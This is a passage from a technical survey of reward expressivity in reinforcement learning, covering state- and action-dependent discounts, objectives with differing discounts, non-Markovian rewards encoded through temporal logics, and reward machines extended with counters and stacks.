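| Start high, wait a step, jump twice | 60 | 60 |

Staying high should be much better than staying in the middle, but the rewards reverse that order. Changing the constant discount γ doesn't fix this. Waiting a step in the middle turns a plan worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. The reward for waiting a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so staying in the middle is worth exactly 10 more than staying high for every γ.

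With separate discounts, all seven utilities fit. One solution gives a step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. All other discounts are 0.9.

The example depends on the two plans that involve waiting, which a stationary policy can't carry out. Without them, a constant discount of 0.9 matches the other five utilities exactly, with rewards of 5, 0 and 10 for staying on the high, middle and low paths. The example is therefore a problem for a designer who cares about the exact strength of her preferences over all plans, including those that change with time. It doesn't show that a constant discount fails to rank the stationary policies.

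Pitis then derives the form of the discount from seven axioms. The objects of preference are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on what happened earlier. Four of the axioms are the standard ones for expected utility, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced. The other three are specific to decisions over time:

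- Alice is indifferent between two policies that produce the same behavior from a given state.
- Her preferences are dynamically consistent: the way she ranks future plans before an action is the way she ranks them once Bob has taken it.
- Rewards in the very distant future make a vanishing difference.

The main result is that for some functions R and Γ, with Γ always positive, the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

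U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

To see why, fix s and a and let only the later policy Π vary. The left side measures how good each Π looks before the action, and E[U(s′, Π)] measures how good it looks afterward. Dynamic consistency requires both to rank all lotteries over later policies the same way, so, as expected-utility functions, they can differ only in their zero point and unit. R(s, a) is the shift in the zero point, and Γ(s, a) is the change of unit. The argument does not require Γ(s, a) to be the same for every state and action.

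The discount doesn't have to be below 1 either. Suppose that each time the agent tries to stay on the high path, it slips to the middle with probability 1/2, and that the step has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. If the agent jumps to the low path whenever it slips, its utility after a slip is 80, and its utility on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. This is finite because the agent stays high only half the time, so each further step on the high path is weighted by another factor of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The discounted rewards would add up to infinity on a trajectory that never left the high path, but such a trajectory has probability zero.

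Two economists, Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983, had derived similar equations in which the discount never exceeds 1. They required every conceivable sequence of outcomes to have a bounded utility. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't need preferences over sequences that can't occur, just as a chess program doesn't need to evaluate playing the same opening move over and over. A discount above 1 can't be a probability of continuing, so it falls outside White's definition. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derives a reward and a discount that depend on the state and action, for agents that choose partly at random, but it caps the discount.

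Pitis also proves that a constant discount is enough if only the optimum matters. Let U\* be the utility of acting optimally. For any constant γ below 1, the reward U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)] has the same optimal policy and the same optimal values as the original preferences. The third column of the table uses this reward. An agent on the high path that maximizes it will correctly jump down at once, but the reward misranks two of the plans that an imperfectly trained agent might follow. Alice also needs to know the optimal utilities before she can write this reward down.

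Choosing the discounts by hand could also be difficult. Pitis notes that small changes matter a great deal. For example, raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 makes an endless stream of equal rewards 11% more valuable.

Bowling and colleagues give a condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, for preferences over histories instead of prospects. Let A and B be two lotteries over histories, and let t·A be A with the transition t added at the front. Under this condition, adding t to both lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between a lottery that gives t·A and B with probabilities in the ratio 1 to γ(t) and one that gives t·B and A in the same ratio. If preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the condition holds exactly when their utility function u satisfies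 u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for some Markov reward r, with discount γ(t), and every history h. Bowling and colleagues have checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Abel and Ho point out that applying it to policies takes further assumptions linking preferences over policies to preferences over outcomes.

### Objectives with different discounts

The axioms have a surprising consequence when Alice has two objectives that discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates it with procrastination. There is one state, and at every step Bob either works or plays. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Working earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Alice adds the two discounted returns together. At the start, each step contributes the following:

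| Step | If Bob plays | If Bob works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

From step 1 on, working is worth more than playing, so the best plan is to play once and then work forever. Its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, compared with 3 for always working and 1 for always playing. But if Bob evaluates his plans afresh at step 1, the values in the first row of the table apply again. Playing now is worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so he plays again and puts work off until the next step. The same happens at every step, so he never works.

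No Markov reward on the single state can make "play once, then work" the only optimal plan, because some stationary policy is always optimal. With one state, the only stationary policies are always working, always playing and mixing the two at random. The result still holds if each action has its own discount.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. No method can combine arbitrary objectives, including ones with different discounts, into one set of preferences over prospects if every objective must matter and the preferences must satisfy the expected-utility axioms, dynamic consistency and *Pareto indifference*. Pareto indifference is Harsanyi's condition that Alice is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good under every objective.

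The core of the proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which requires the combined value to be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose two plans begin with the same action, and after it their values differ by D₁ on the first objective and D₂ on the second. Their combined values then differ by w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ after the action and by w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ before it. Dynamic consistency requires the earlier difference to be a fixed multiple, γ\*, of the later one. If the plans differ only on the first objective, then D₂ = 0 and γ\* = γ₁. If they differ only on the second, then γ\* = γ₂. Since γ\* is fixed, the two discounts must be equal, as the earlier results on weighted sums assumed.

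Alice could avoid the problem by imposing one discount on both objectives. Pitis leaves open whether an objectively correct discount exists that would justify this. If the objectives belong to two people, a shared discount overrides how at least one of them values the future.

Alice can instead let the weights depend on history. After each step, she multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount, so the weights in the example become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, then 0.25 and 0.81. Bob then continues with the original plan instead of starting again. To make the reward Markov, Alice adds one number yᵢ per objective to the state. It starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by γᵢ/γ\*, where γ\* is now the discount Bob uses for the combined reward. The reward at each step is the sum of wᵢ · yᵢ · Rᵢ.

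With γ\* = 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play shrinks by a factor of 5/9 at each step. Working therefore always earns 0.3, while playing earns 0.5 at first, then 0.28, then 0.15. Bob plays once and works after that, for a return of 3.2. If the original discounts are constant, a clock in the state could replace the extra numbers equally well. The numbers are most useful when the discounts depend on states and actions, because without them the state would have to store the whole history.

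The theorem doesn't determine γ\*. Pitis suggests several options, such as the highest individual discount, but treats the choice as a question of values and leaves it open. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies dynamic consistency to a plan paired with a record that is updated at each step, so preferences can depend on the past and still be consistent.

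A consistent plan isn't always desirable, because the preferences at step 0 determine everything that follows. This may be reasonable for a week of work and play, but less so for a system that serves several generations of people. Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which moves the weights part of the way back toward current preferences at every step. A parameter η sets how much the past counts. In a numerical example, Alice's taste shifts over ten steps toward playing only occasionally. With η = 1, Bob follows the original plan forever, which has a value of 3.2 under the preferences at step 0. With η = 0.9, he plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, and the value by the same measure is 3.105. With η = 0, he plays for the first five steps, and the value drops to 2.635.

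### Where a freer discount doesn't help

No choice of transition-dependent discounts makes XOR expressible, because a discount can't reverse a preference about the future. In the two-state example, the eight rankings that Alice still can't produce are those that contain XOR or its mirror image.

Risk aversion can require the same kind of reversal. In the earlier example with √G, Bob should play safe if he has received nothing and gamble if he has received 25. No discount on the transitions can make him do both from the same state. Bowling and colleagues attribute a similar case to a violation of temporal γ-indifference.

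Other objectives violate the axioms of expected utility regardless of how rewards are discounted. Suppose Alice wants the highest average profit for which average safety is at least 0. Plan A has profit 5 and safety 0, and plan B has profit 10 and safety −1, so she prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides between the plan she chooses and a third plan with profit 0 and safety 1. Choosing A gives an average profit of 2.5 and safety of 0.5, while choosing B gives 5 and 0. B now meets the safety limit and earns more, so she prefers it. The independence axiom rules out this switch, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their theorem doesn't cover constrained tasks.

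Lexicographic priorities violate the continuity axiom instead, because no gain on the second objective can make up for any loss on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that if preferences satisfy the remaining expected-utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ, they correspond to a Markov reward with several components, which Bob compares in order of priority. All the components share the same discount, so such a task needs more than one reward number per step rather than a different discount.

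## Rewards that depend on history, and how to make them Markov again

Some tasks have no Markov reward until Alice adds something to the state, such as a clock, the return so far or a note that a plate is already clean. Instead of working out by hand what each task needs, she could write the reward as a function of the whole history and have a program find which parts of it Bob has to remember.

A decision process whose reward depends on history is a *non-Markovian reward decision process*, or NMRDP. Its states, actions, transition probabilities and discount are the same as before, but the reward at step t is a function R(hₜ) of the whole history hₜ = s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of γᵗR(hₜ). *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) defines a policy for an NMRDP as a function from sequences of states, rather than single states, to actions.

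Everyday instructions often involve rewards that depend on history. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't received it yet. This reward isn't Markov if the state records only current requests and deliveries. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. They also mention goals that matter only the first time they are achieved.

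If Alice's preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the four expected-utility axioms, history-dependent rewards can in principle express them. Her preferences then have a utility function u, and Bowling and colleagues point out that she can reward each transition t after history h with u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, apart from a constant. This doesn't require temporal γ-indifference. She can also reproduce any consistent ordering of N-step trajectories, including the dishwashing one, by giving all the reward at the last step. But computing such a reward may require a complete record of the run, so in practice we need to know how little memory is enough.

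### Turning the past into state variables

Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed a general method in 1996. Alice writes the behavior she wants to reward in a temporal logic of the past, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- "previously f" means that f was true one step ago;
- "once f" means that f has been true at some step up to now;
- "f since g" means that g was true at some step and f has been true at every step after it.

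She attaches a number to each formula, and Bob earns that number at every step where the formula is true. To reward the first delivery, she writes "delivery, and not previously once delivery". To reward coffee on request, she writes "coffee, and previously (no coffee since request)".

In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) turn such formulas into state variables. For the coffee formula, the procedure goes as follows.

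1. Find the parts of the formula that refer to the past. Here the only one that needs a variable is "previously (no coffee since request)". Call it w, for "a request is waiting".
2. Work out how w changes. "f since g" is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and "f since g" was true one step ago. So w will be true at the next step if someone makes a request now, or if w is true and Bob brings no coffee now.
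3. Add w to the state and replace the formula with a Markov reward: 1 for bringing coffee when w is true.
4. Solve the expanded process with any standard algorithm.

| Step | Event | w | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | false | 0 |
| 1 | nothing | true | 0 |
| 2 | coffee | true | 1 |
| 3 | coffee | false | 0 |
| 4 | request | false | 0 |
| 5 | coffee | true | 1 |

Together with the current state, the added variables must determine whether each reward formula is true and what their own next values will be. Bacchus and colleagues show that it is enough to add one variable for each subformula whose main operator is temporal, with "previously" put in front of the subformula unless it already starts with it. For example, "once (p since (q or previously r))" needs three variables: t₁ for "previously" followed by the whole formula, t₂ for "previously (p since (q or previously r))", and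 t₃ for "previously r". The formula is true now if q, t₃ or t₁ is true, or if p and t₂ are both true. The number of variables is never more than the number of temporal operators Alice wrote.

### Why solving the expanded process is enough

Each expanded state is a copy of an original state with some memory attached. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, and Thiébaux and colleagues both adapt the 1996 definition of when an expanded process is equivalent to the original. If histories include actions, it amounts to four conditions:

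- Runs begin in one particular copy of the start state.
- Every copy of a state offers the same actions as the state itself.
- If an action can lead from s to s′, then from any copy of s it can lead to exactly one copy of s′, with the same probability.
- Along every possible run, the Markov reward in the expanded process equals the history-dependent reward in the original.

Under these conditions, an optimal Markov policy for the expanded process gives an optimal history-dependent policy for the original. The start is fixed and every later step determines the next copy, so each possible history matches exactly one expanded history. Bob can therefore follow any expanded policy in the original process by keeping track of which copy he is in. Matching histories have the same probability and the same rewards, so the policy has the same value in both processes.

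The translation also works in the other direction. Bob can follow any history-dependent policy in the expanded process by ignoring the added memory and looking at the original states and actions. The policy's value is again unchanged.

Let π\* be an optimal stationary policy for the expanded process. If that process is finite, such a policy exists because the reward is Markov, and no policy with extra memory can beat it. The translation of π\* is then optimal in the original process, because any history-dependent policy with a higher value there would translate into a policy that beats π\* in the expanded process.

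Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the definition with two states, s₀ and s₁, and a reward for the first visit to s₁. Their expanded process has four states because each original state is paired with a bit recording whether Bob had been in s₁ before the current step. If the reward may depend on the next state, three states are enough: s₀ before the first visit to s₁, s₀ after it, and s₁. Bob then earns the reward when he moves from the first of these states to s₁.

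### Formulas about the future

The 1996 method lists every expanded state before solving the problem. Thiébaux and colleagues wanted to use search algorithms that start from the initial state and build only the part of the process they need. They replaced the logic of the past with a logic of the future that has a special symbol for "the reward arrives now". To reward the first delivery, Alice writes "no delivery until (delivery and reward)".

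After each step, the algorithm rewrites the formula as what must still hold from the next step on. If Bob delivered nothing, the formula stays the same. If he made a delivery, the formula would become false without a reward, so the algorithm gives the reward and has nothing left to track. An expanded state is an original state paired with the remaining formula.

The resulting process is small but not always as small as possible. The algorithm keeps two copies of a state separate if some conceivable future would earn different rewards from them, even when the environment can't produce that future. Suppose Alice rewards q if p was true two steps earlier, and Bob is in a state from which q can never become true. Remembering whether p was true is then useless, but the algorithm can't detect this without looking ahead. Thiébaux and colleagues call this weaker form of minimality "blind minimality".

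Which logic is more natural depends on the task. In their examples, giving children dessert because they were good all day fits the past logic, while promising them a movie if they tidy their room fits the future logic. The future logic also lets Alice write formulas that make no sense, such as one that gives a reward now for something that happens at the next step. The algorithm reports an error if such a formula leads to a contradiction.

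Brafman and colleagues use another logic of the future, LDLf, which describes finite runs and includes regular expressions. They translate each formula into a finite automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the run, and the expanded state records each automaton's current state. LDLf can express some patterns that the logic of the past can't, such as "p has been true throughout, and the number of steps is even". Neither logic can require equal numbers of steps to the left and right, because that takes a counter with no upper limit. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) keeps the automata but lets the basic facts be arithmetic conditions, such as being within a given distance of a box that weighs less than 10.

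A formula that sounds right as an instruction can be a poor reward. One of Brafman and colleagues' examples is "every request for coffee is eventually served". Bob earns the reward after every step when the history so far satisfies the formula, including any step when no request is waiting. He would earn as much in a building where nobody asks for coffee as in one where he serves everyone at once. The paper also describes a version that rewards only complete runs. Bob gets an extra "stop" action and collects the reward for each formula that is true when he stops.

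### How large the expansion gets

A past formula with n temporal operators needs at most n yes-or-no variables, so the number of states grows by a factor of at most 2ⁿ. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) proves a similar linear bound on the added variables when the formula is a goal for a planner. The worst case is much larger for LDLf, where the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. LTLf, a simpler logic, has the same worst case, but its automata are often quite small in practice, according to *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026).

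The kind of reward matters a great deal. Thiébaux and colleagues report these growth rates for the smallest equivalent process when every state can follow every other:

| Bob earns a reward when | Number of states grows by a factor of order |
|---|---|
| n facts are all true for the first time | 1 |
| n facts have come true in sequence from the start | n |
| n facts were all true n steps ago | 2ⁿ |

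In the last row, Bob has to remember, for each of the last n steps, whether all the facts were true. With n = 10, a 25-cell grid could need 25,600 expanded states.

Thiébaux and colleagues also compared the methods in practice. The 1997 method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, and their own method did best when the reward depended on a long sequence of events. In a test with an elevator that earned extra reward for nonstop trips and for keeping certain passengers supervised, the methods could solve only very small problems. A classical planner had found optimal solutions to a version with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much less powerful computer.

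The same experiments revealed a flaw in the 1996 method that was supposed to produce the smallest process. With n equal rewards, one for each fact that was true a step ago, the future-logic method at most tripled the number of states, while the 1996 method multiplied it by a factor proportional to n. The 1996 method assigned histories to different states when different formulas were true, even if the histories led to the same total reward.

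Brafman and colleagues' minimality theorem has the same gap. They prove that if each formula's automaton is as small as possible, so is the expanded process, but they assume in the proof that the expanded process must track every formula separately. If "p was true a step ago" and "q was true a step ago" each earn 1, Bob's reward depends only on how many of the two are true, so histories that differ only in whether p or q was true could share an expanded state.

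Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, grade formulas from 0 to 1, so the agent can get partial credit. The number of states in their reward monitors grows only linearly with the length of the formula, but the monitors also have registers that store values such as the best score so far. The paper's expanded process leaves these registers out of the state, so its claim that a Markov policy is enough can fail.

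For example, suppose the reward is Bob's best score so far, and at the last step he can take a guaranteed score of 0.5 or a gamble that scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If his best score is 0, he should take the 0.5. If it is 0.6, he should gamble, because his final best score would then average 0.76, whereas taking the 0.5 would leave it at 0.6. He has to see the register that holds his best score to choose correctly, and including it makes the state space much larger than the linear bound suggests.

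### XOR with one remembered action

A single remembered action makes the XOR task expressible in the alternating two-state environment. Alice splits s₁ into two copies according to what Bob did in s₀:

| Expanded state | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ after a₁ | 0 | 1 |
| s₁ after a₂ | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 1/2, Bob's discounted visits to s₁ add up to 2/3. Policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ earn a reward of 1 on each visit, so both have a value of 2/3, the highest possible, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ have a value of 0. The reward expresses the task on both the equal and the range reading, because a₁ no longer has one fixed reward in s₁.

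The same three expanded states are enough to produce all 24 rankings of the four policies. A Markov reward on the original states could produce only eight, and transition-dependent discounts raised this to 16. For example, to get the ranking π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₂, π₂₁, Alice gives rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in s₁ for the corresponding pairs of actions, and the policies then have values of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

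Alice can now also penalize the policy that tosses a coin at every step. Any Markov reward on the original states that favored both good policies had to favor this one too. With the reward in the table, the coin-tossing policy has a value of 1/3, half that of π₁₂ or π₂₁.

But Bob's policies may now use memory too, so the reward ranks many more policies than the four Alice had in mind. Over ten steps, he can produce 1,024 different sequences of actions, but only four come from deterministic stationary policies. The reward in the table makes 32 of the 1,024 optimal, because Bob can behave like π₁₂ on one round trip and like π₂₁ on the next. Alice's original task doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, she can split s₀ as well and give a reward of 1 whenever Bob's action differs from his previous one, in either state. Then only the two sequences that alternate actions throughout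 are optimal.

Bob must also have access to the memory that the reward uses. If a request for coffee is visible only at the moment someone makes it, and Bob's policy depends only on the original state, he can't tell a moment later whether anyone is waiting. He then can't reliably do what Alice rewards, even though she rewards the right behavior.

### What memory cannot supply

A history-dependent reward still gives each run a return, and a policy's value is the average of these returns, weighted by the probability of each run. Value is therefore linear in these probabilities, just as it is linear in the occupancy measure for Markov rewards. In both cases, linearity makes some preferences between policies impossible to express.

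Suppose Alice tells Bob to "always move in the same direction" on a three-by-three grid. Bob starts in a random cell and stays where he is when he walks into a wall. If Alice records his last move and penalizes every change of direction, her four acceptable policies all have the maximum value, 0. But a policy M that goes left in the top row and right in the other two also has value 0, because Bob never leaves his row and so never changes direction during a run.

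No history-dependent reward can fix this. Let M′ be the reverse of M, going right in the top row and left elsewhere. Every run of M or M′ is also a run of "always left" or "always right", and

V(M) + V(M′) = V(always left) + V(always right)

for every such reward. This is XOR again, with starting rows in place of states. If Alice wants one direction within each run, memory solves her problem. If she wants Bob to use the same direction in every run, it doesn't.

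Memory can't separate policies that differ only in states Bob never reaches, either, because they still produce the same runs.

Probability thresholds are also hard to express with Markov rewards. Suppose Alice wants a parcel to arrive on time with probability at least 0.9 and considers all policies that achieve this equally good. Policy A always succeeds, B succeeds with probability 0.8, and C tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them, so it succeeds with probability 0.9. C's value is the average of A's and B's, so if A and C have the same value, B must have it too, even though B misses the threshold.

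Alice can still give a reward at the end of an episode for satisfying the formula. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that this reward recovers the probability of satisfying it. On the range reading, the reward can express "at least 0.9", because every policy that meets the threshold has a higher value than every policy that misses it. It can't express "between 0.4 and 0.6", because a fair coin toss between certain success and certain failure would need a higher value than either, and its value lies between theirs.

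Even when the requirement is "at least 0.9", Bob will keep raising the probability past the threshold, no matter how much extra fuel that uses. If Alice subtracts reward for fuel use, he may earn more by letting the probability fall below 0.9. Thiébaux and colleagues point to separate work on probabilistic temporal logics, in which a designer can state a threshold directly instead of encoding it in a reward.

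## Reward machines: finite automata that pay rewards

Alice can also write the automaton herself, instead of having a program produce it from a formula, and assign a reward to each step it takes. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 and developed it in *Reward Machines* (2020), mainly to make learning faster. Bob usually has to discover the reward by trial and error, even though somebody wrote the program that computes it. If that program is a small automaton, Alice can show it to him.

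### States, labels and rewards

A reward machine has a finite set of states, separate from the environment's states. One is the start state, and some may be terminal states that end the task. Alice also lists the events that matter, such as "coffee" and "office", and writes a labelling function that takes Bob's latest transition (state, action and next state) and returns the events that just occurred. These events and the current machine state determine the next machine state.

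In a *simple* reward machine, they also determine the reward, which is a number. In the general version, each machine state has its own Markov reward function, which scores Bob's transitions while the machine is in that state.

In the paper's running example, Bob has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. A simple reward machine for this task has two non-terminal states:

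| Machine state | Labels | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office, no decoration | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose Bob passes the office on his way to the coffee machine and then comes back:

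| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | office | u₁ → delivered | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Arriving at the office earns a reward of 0 at step 0 and 1 at step 4, so the reward isn't Markov if the state records only Bob's location. It becomes Markov when the state also includes the machine state.

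### What a finite machine can express

A general reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward, because that state's reward function can be the Markov reward. A simple machine can do this only if the labels distinguish transitions that have different rewards.

A machine with more states can also make the reward depend on history, but only through which of a finite list of regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression describes a pattern using "then", "or" and "repeat any number of times". The sets of sequences described by these patterns are called regular languages, and they are exactly the sets that finite automata can recognize. For example, "coffee at some point, and the office later" describes a regular language. The history-dependent reward for XOR needs two machine states, one for each action Bob could have taken in s₀.

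*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that no reward machine can express. Bob sees the letter A some number of times, then sees B, and must then visit C exactly as many times as he saw A. That number varies between runs and has no upper limit.

To see why this is impossible, suppose a reward machine with m states rewards Bob correctly. Consider its state after one A, after two, and so on up to m + 1. There are more counts than states, so two different counts, i and j, must lead to the same state. After either count, the machine gives the same rewards for the same continuation. It has to reward Bob for B followed by i visits to C after i A's, so it also wrongly rewards him for this after j A's.

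The proof works only if N is unlimited. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of something reward machines can't do, but a reward machine can count up to any fixed limit. If N is at most 10, a machine with 21 non-terminal states is enough: 11 to count the A's from 0 to 10, and 10 to count down the visits to C.

### How Bob learns from the machine

Bob can run ordinary Q-learning on the expanded states, but this doesn't use what he knows about the machine. Suppose he reaches the office without coffee. Q-learning records only that this move earned nothing in u₀. Bob could also look up what the same move would have done in u₁, which is complete the task and earn 1. *Counterfactual experience* does this for every machine state after every real step, so Bob may already know the way to the office by the time he finds the coffee.

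Q-learning with counterfactual experience still converges to an optimal policy if Bob keeps trying every action in every expanded state. The machine state doesn't affect where an action takes him, so the imagined transitions occur with the right probabilities. The group's 2018 method, QRM, applies the same idea with a separate value function for each machine state. The two methods are identical if Bob stores values in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while the newer method trains one network for all of them.

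A hierarchical method splits the task up instead. For each possible move between machine states, Bob learns a policy (an "option") that tries to trigger the move as quickly as possible, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. Learning can be fast this way, but each option ignores what comes after its move, so Bob learns to go to the nearest coffee machine even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

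Bob can also get extra rewards for progress through the machine, a technique called reward shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues first compute v(u), the best return from each machine state u if Bob could trigger any label at will. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 in u₀, 1 in u₁ and 0 in the terminal states. Bob then gets an extra v(u) − γv(u′) for each move from u to u′. This is 0.09 for every step he stays in u₀, 0.1 for every step he stays in u₁, and 1 for the delivery.

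Bob also gets 0.9 for stepping on a decoration before he has coffee, but this doesn't favor doing so, because shaping raises the return of every run by exactly 0.9. The run in the table goes from 0.656 to 1.556, while stepping on a decoration at once and wandering forever without coffee both go from 0 to 0.9. The extra rewards therefore don't change which policies are better, but they do affect how easily Bob can find them.

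In the office world, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on four tasks at once and repeated the experiment 60 times. Counterfactual experience soon led to optimal policies and did far better than plain Q-learning. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. Shaping helped plain Q-learning and counterfactual experience in this and another grid world, but not in environments with continuous states.

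In one task, a simulated robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as possible. It completed 9 laps on average with counterfactual experience. With the hierarchical method it completed about 6, because it ran to each point at full speed and overshot. The standard algorithm without either method did no better than random, even after 30 million training steps.

In the other task, the robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, where it received the only large reward. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps, because each option received a bonus at its own marker. Counterfactual experience was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs, because imagining a different machine state rarely produced a reward.

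Counterfactual experience and the hierarchical method both need more computation per step than plain Q-learning. In a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, training took an average of 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning, 49 minutes with counterfactual experience and 62 minutes with the hierarchical method, but plain Q-learning made little progress there.

### Adding counters

Bester and colleagues extend reward machines with counters. The resulting *counting reward automaton* can add to or subtract from its counters at each step, and its next move can depend on whether each counter is zero. The task with A, B and C then takes two non-terminal states and one counter. The automaton adds 1 for each A, changes state at B, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives the reward when the counter reaches zero.

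With two counters, such an automaton can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of what computer programs can do. Some formal languages can't be recognized by any program, so Bester and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the automaton can handle rewards based on any formal language. A reward also has to arrive at every step, so Alice can use only rewards that a program can finish computing.

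Counters make the automaton smaller but not Bob's learning problem, because he has to take their values into account. If N is at most 10 in a 25-cell grid, the counting automaton gives up to 2 × 11 × 25 = 550 expanded states, while the finite machine with 21 states gives 21 × 25 = 525.

One of the paper's experiments used a similar letter task. Over 40 trials, agents with one counting automaton learned it in fewer steps than agents with a separate reward machine for each N. But a single larger reward machine would also have let Bob share experience across different values of N.

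The benefit is clearer for Alice. In another task, Bob collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee per item and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters regardless of the amount of mail, while the equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum amount. Generating the reward machines required a program, and the paper notes that such machines are hard to check.

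### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead. A stack is a list of symbols that the machine can add, read or remove only at the top. In the paper's example, Bob finds treasure in a maze and must leave by retracing his path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, the top symbol determines Bob's next move, and the machine removes that symbol after he makes the move.

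Varricchione and colleagues place these machines on the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies formal languages by how powerful a machine is needed to recognize them:

| Memory besides machine states | Languages | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| None | regular | coffee, then the office |
| One stack | deterministic context-free | retrace a path of any length |
| Two or more counters | recursively enumerable | equal amounts of mail, coffee and deliveries |

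A single counter is strictly weaker than a stack, but it is enough for the letter task.

The number of stack contents Bob must tell apart depends on how much of the stack he sees. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are more than a trillion possible stacks. If Bob sees only the top symbol, there are five possibilities, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, for some tasks a stack can handle, using counters instead doesn't avoid the larger number. The number of counter settings for these tasks must grow exponentially with the length of the run, because every possible path needs its own setting.

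Seeing only the top k symbols is risky because the best action might depend on a symbol further down. The paper's test for whether this is safe requires expanded states that differ only below the top k symbols to have the same value and the same optimal actions. Requiring the same value is unnecessarily strict. In the maze, Bob might reach the same cell by a short path or a long one, with the same symbol on top. If γ < 1 and the reward comes at the exit, the value is lower after the long path, so the test fails. But Bob should reverse his last move in both cases, so seeing the top symbol is enough.

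In the experiments, agents that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. Agents that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did agents that used a counting automaton with plain Q-learning. Agents that used a counting automaton with counterfactual experience never succeeded. The time limit on episodes put the counting automata at a disadvantage, because recording a single move could take exponentially many small additions.

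In a delivery task, agents that combined a stack with the hierarchical method trained on four deliveries and could complete eight in tests. A stack also helped in a continuous environment where Bob had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond to whether each number was odd or even, in reverse order. On the larger of two maps, only the agent with the pushdown machine learned to do this consistently, while an agent whose neural network had a built-in memory did not.

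### Replacing or refining the labels

All these machines need a labelling function, which someone usually has to write for each environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace the labels with formulas about the environment's state. For example, the machine might change state when 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are Bob's coordinates.

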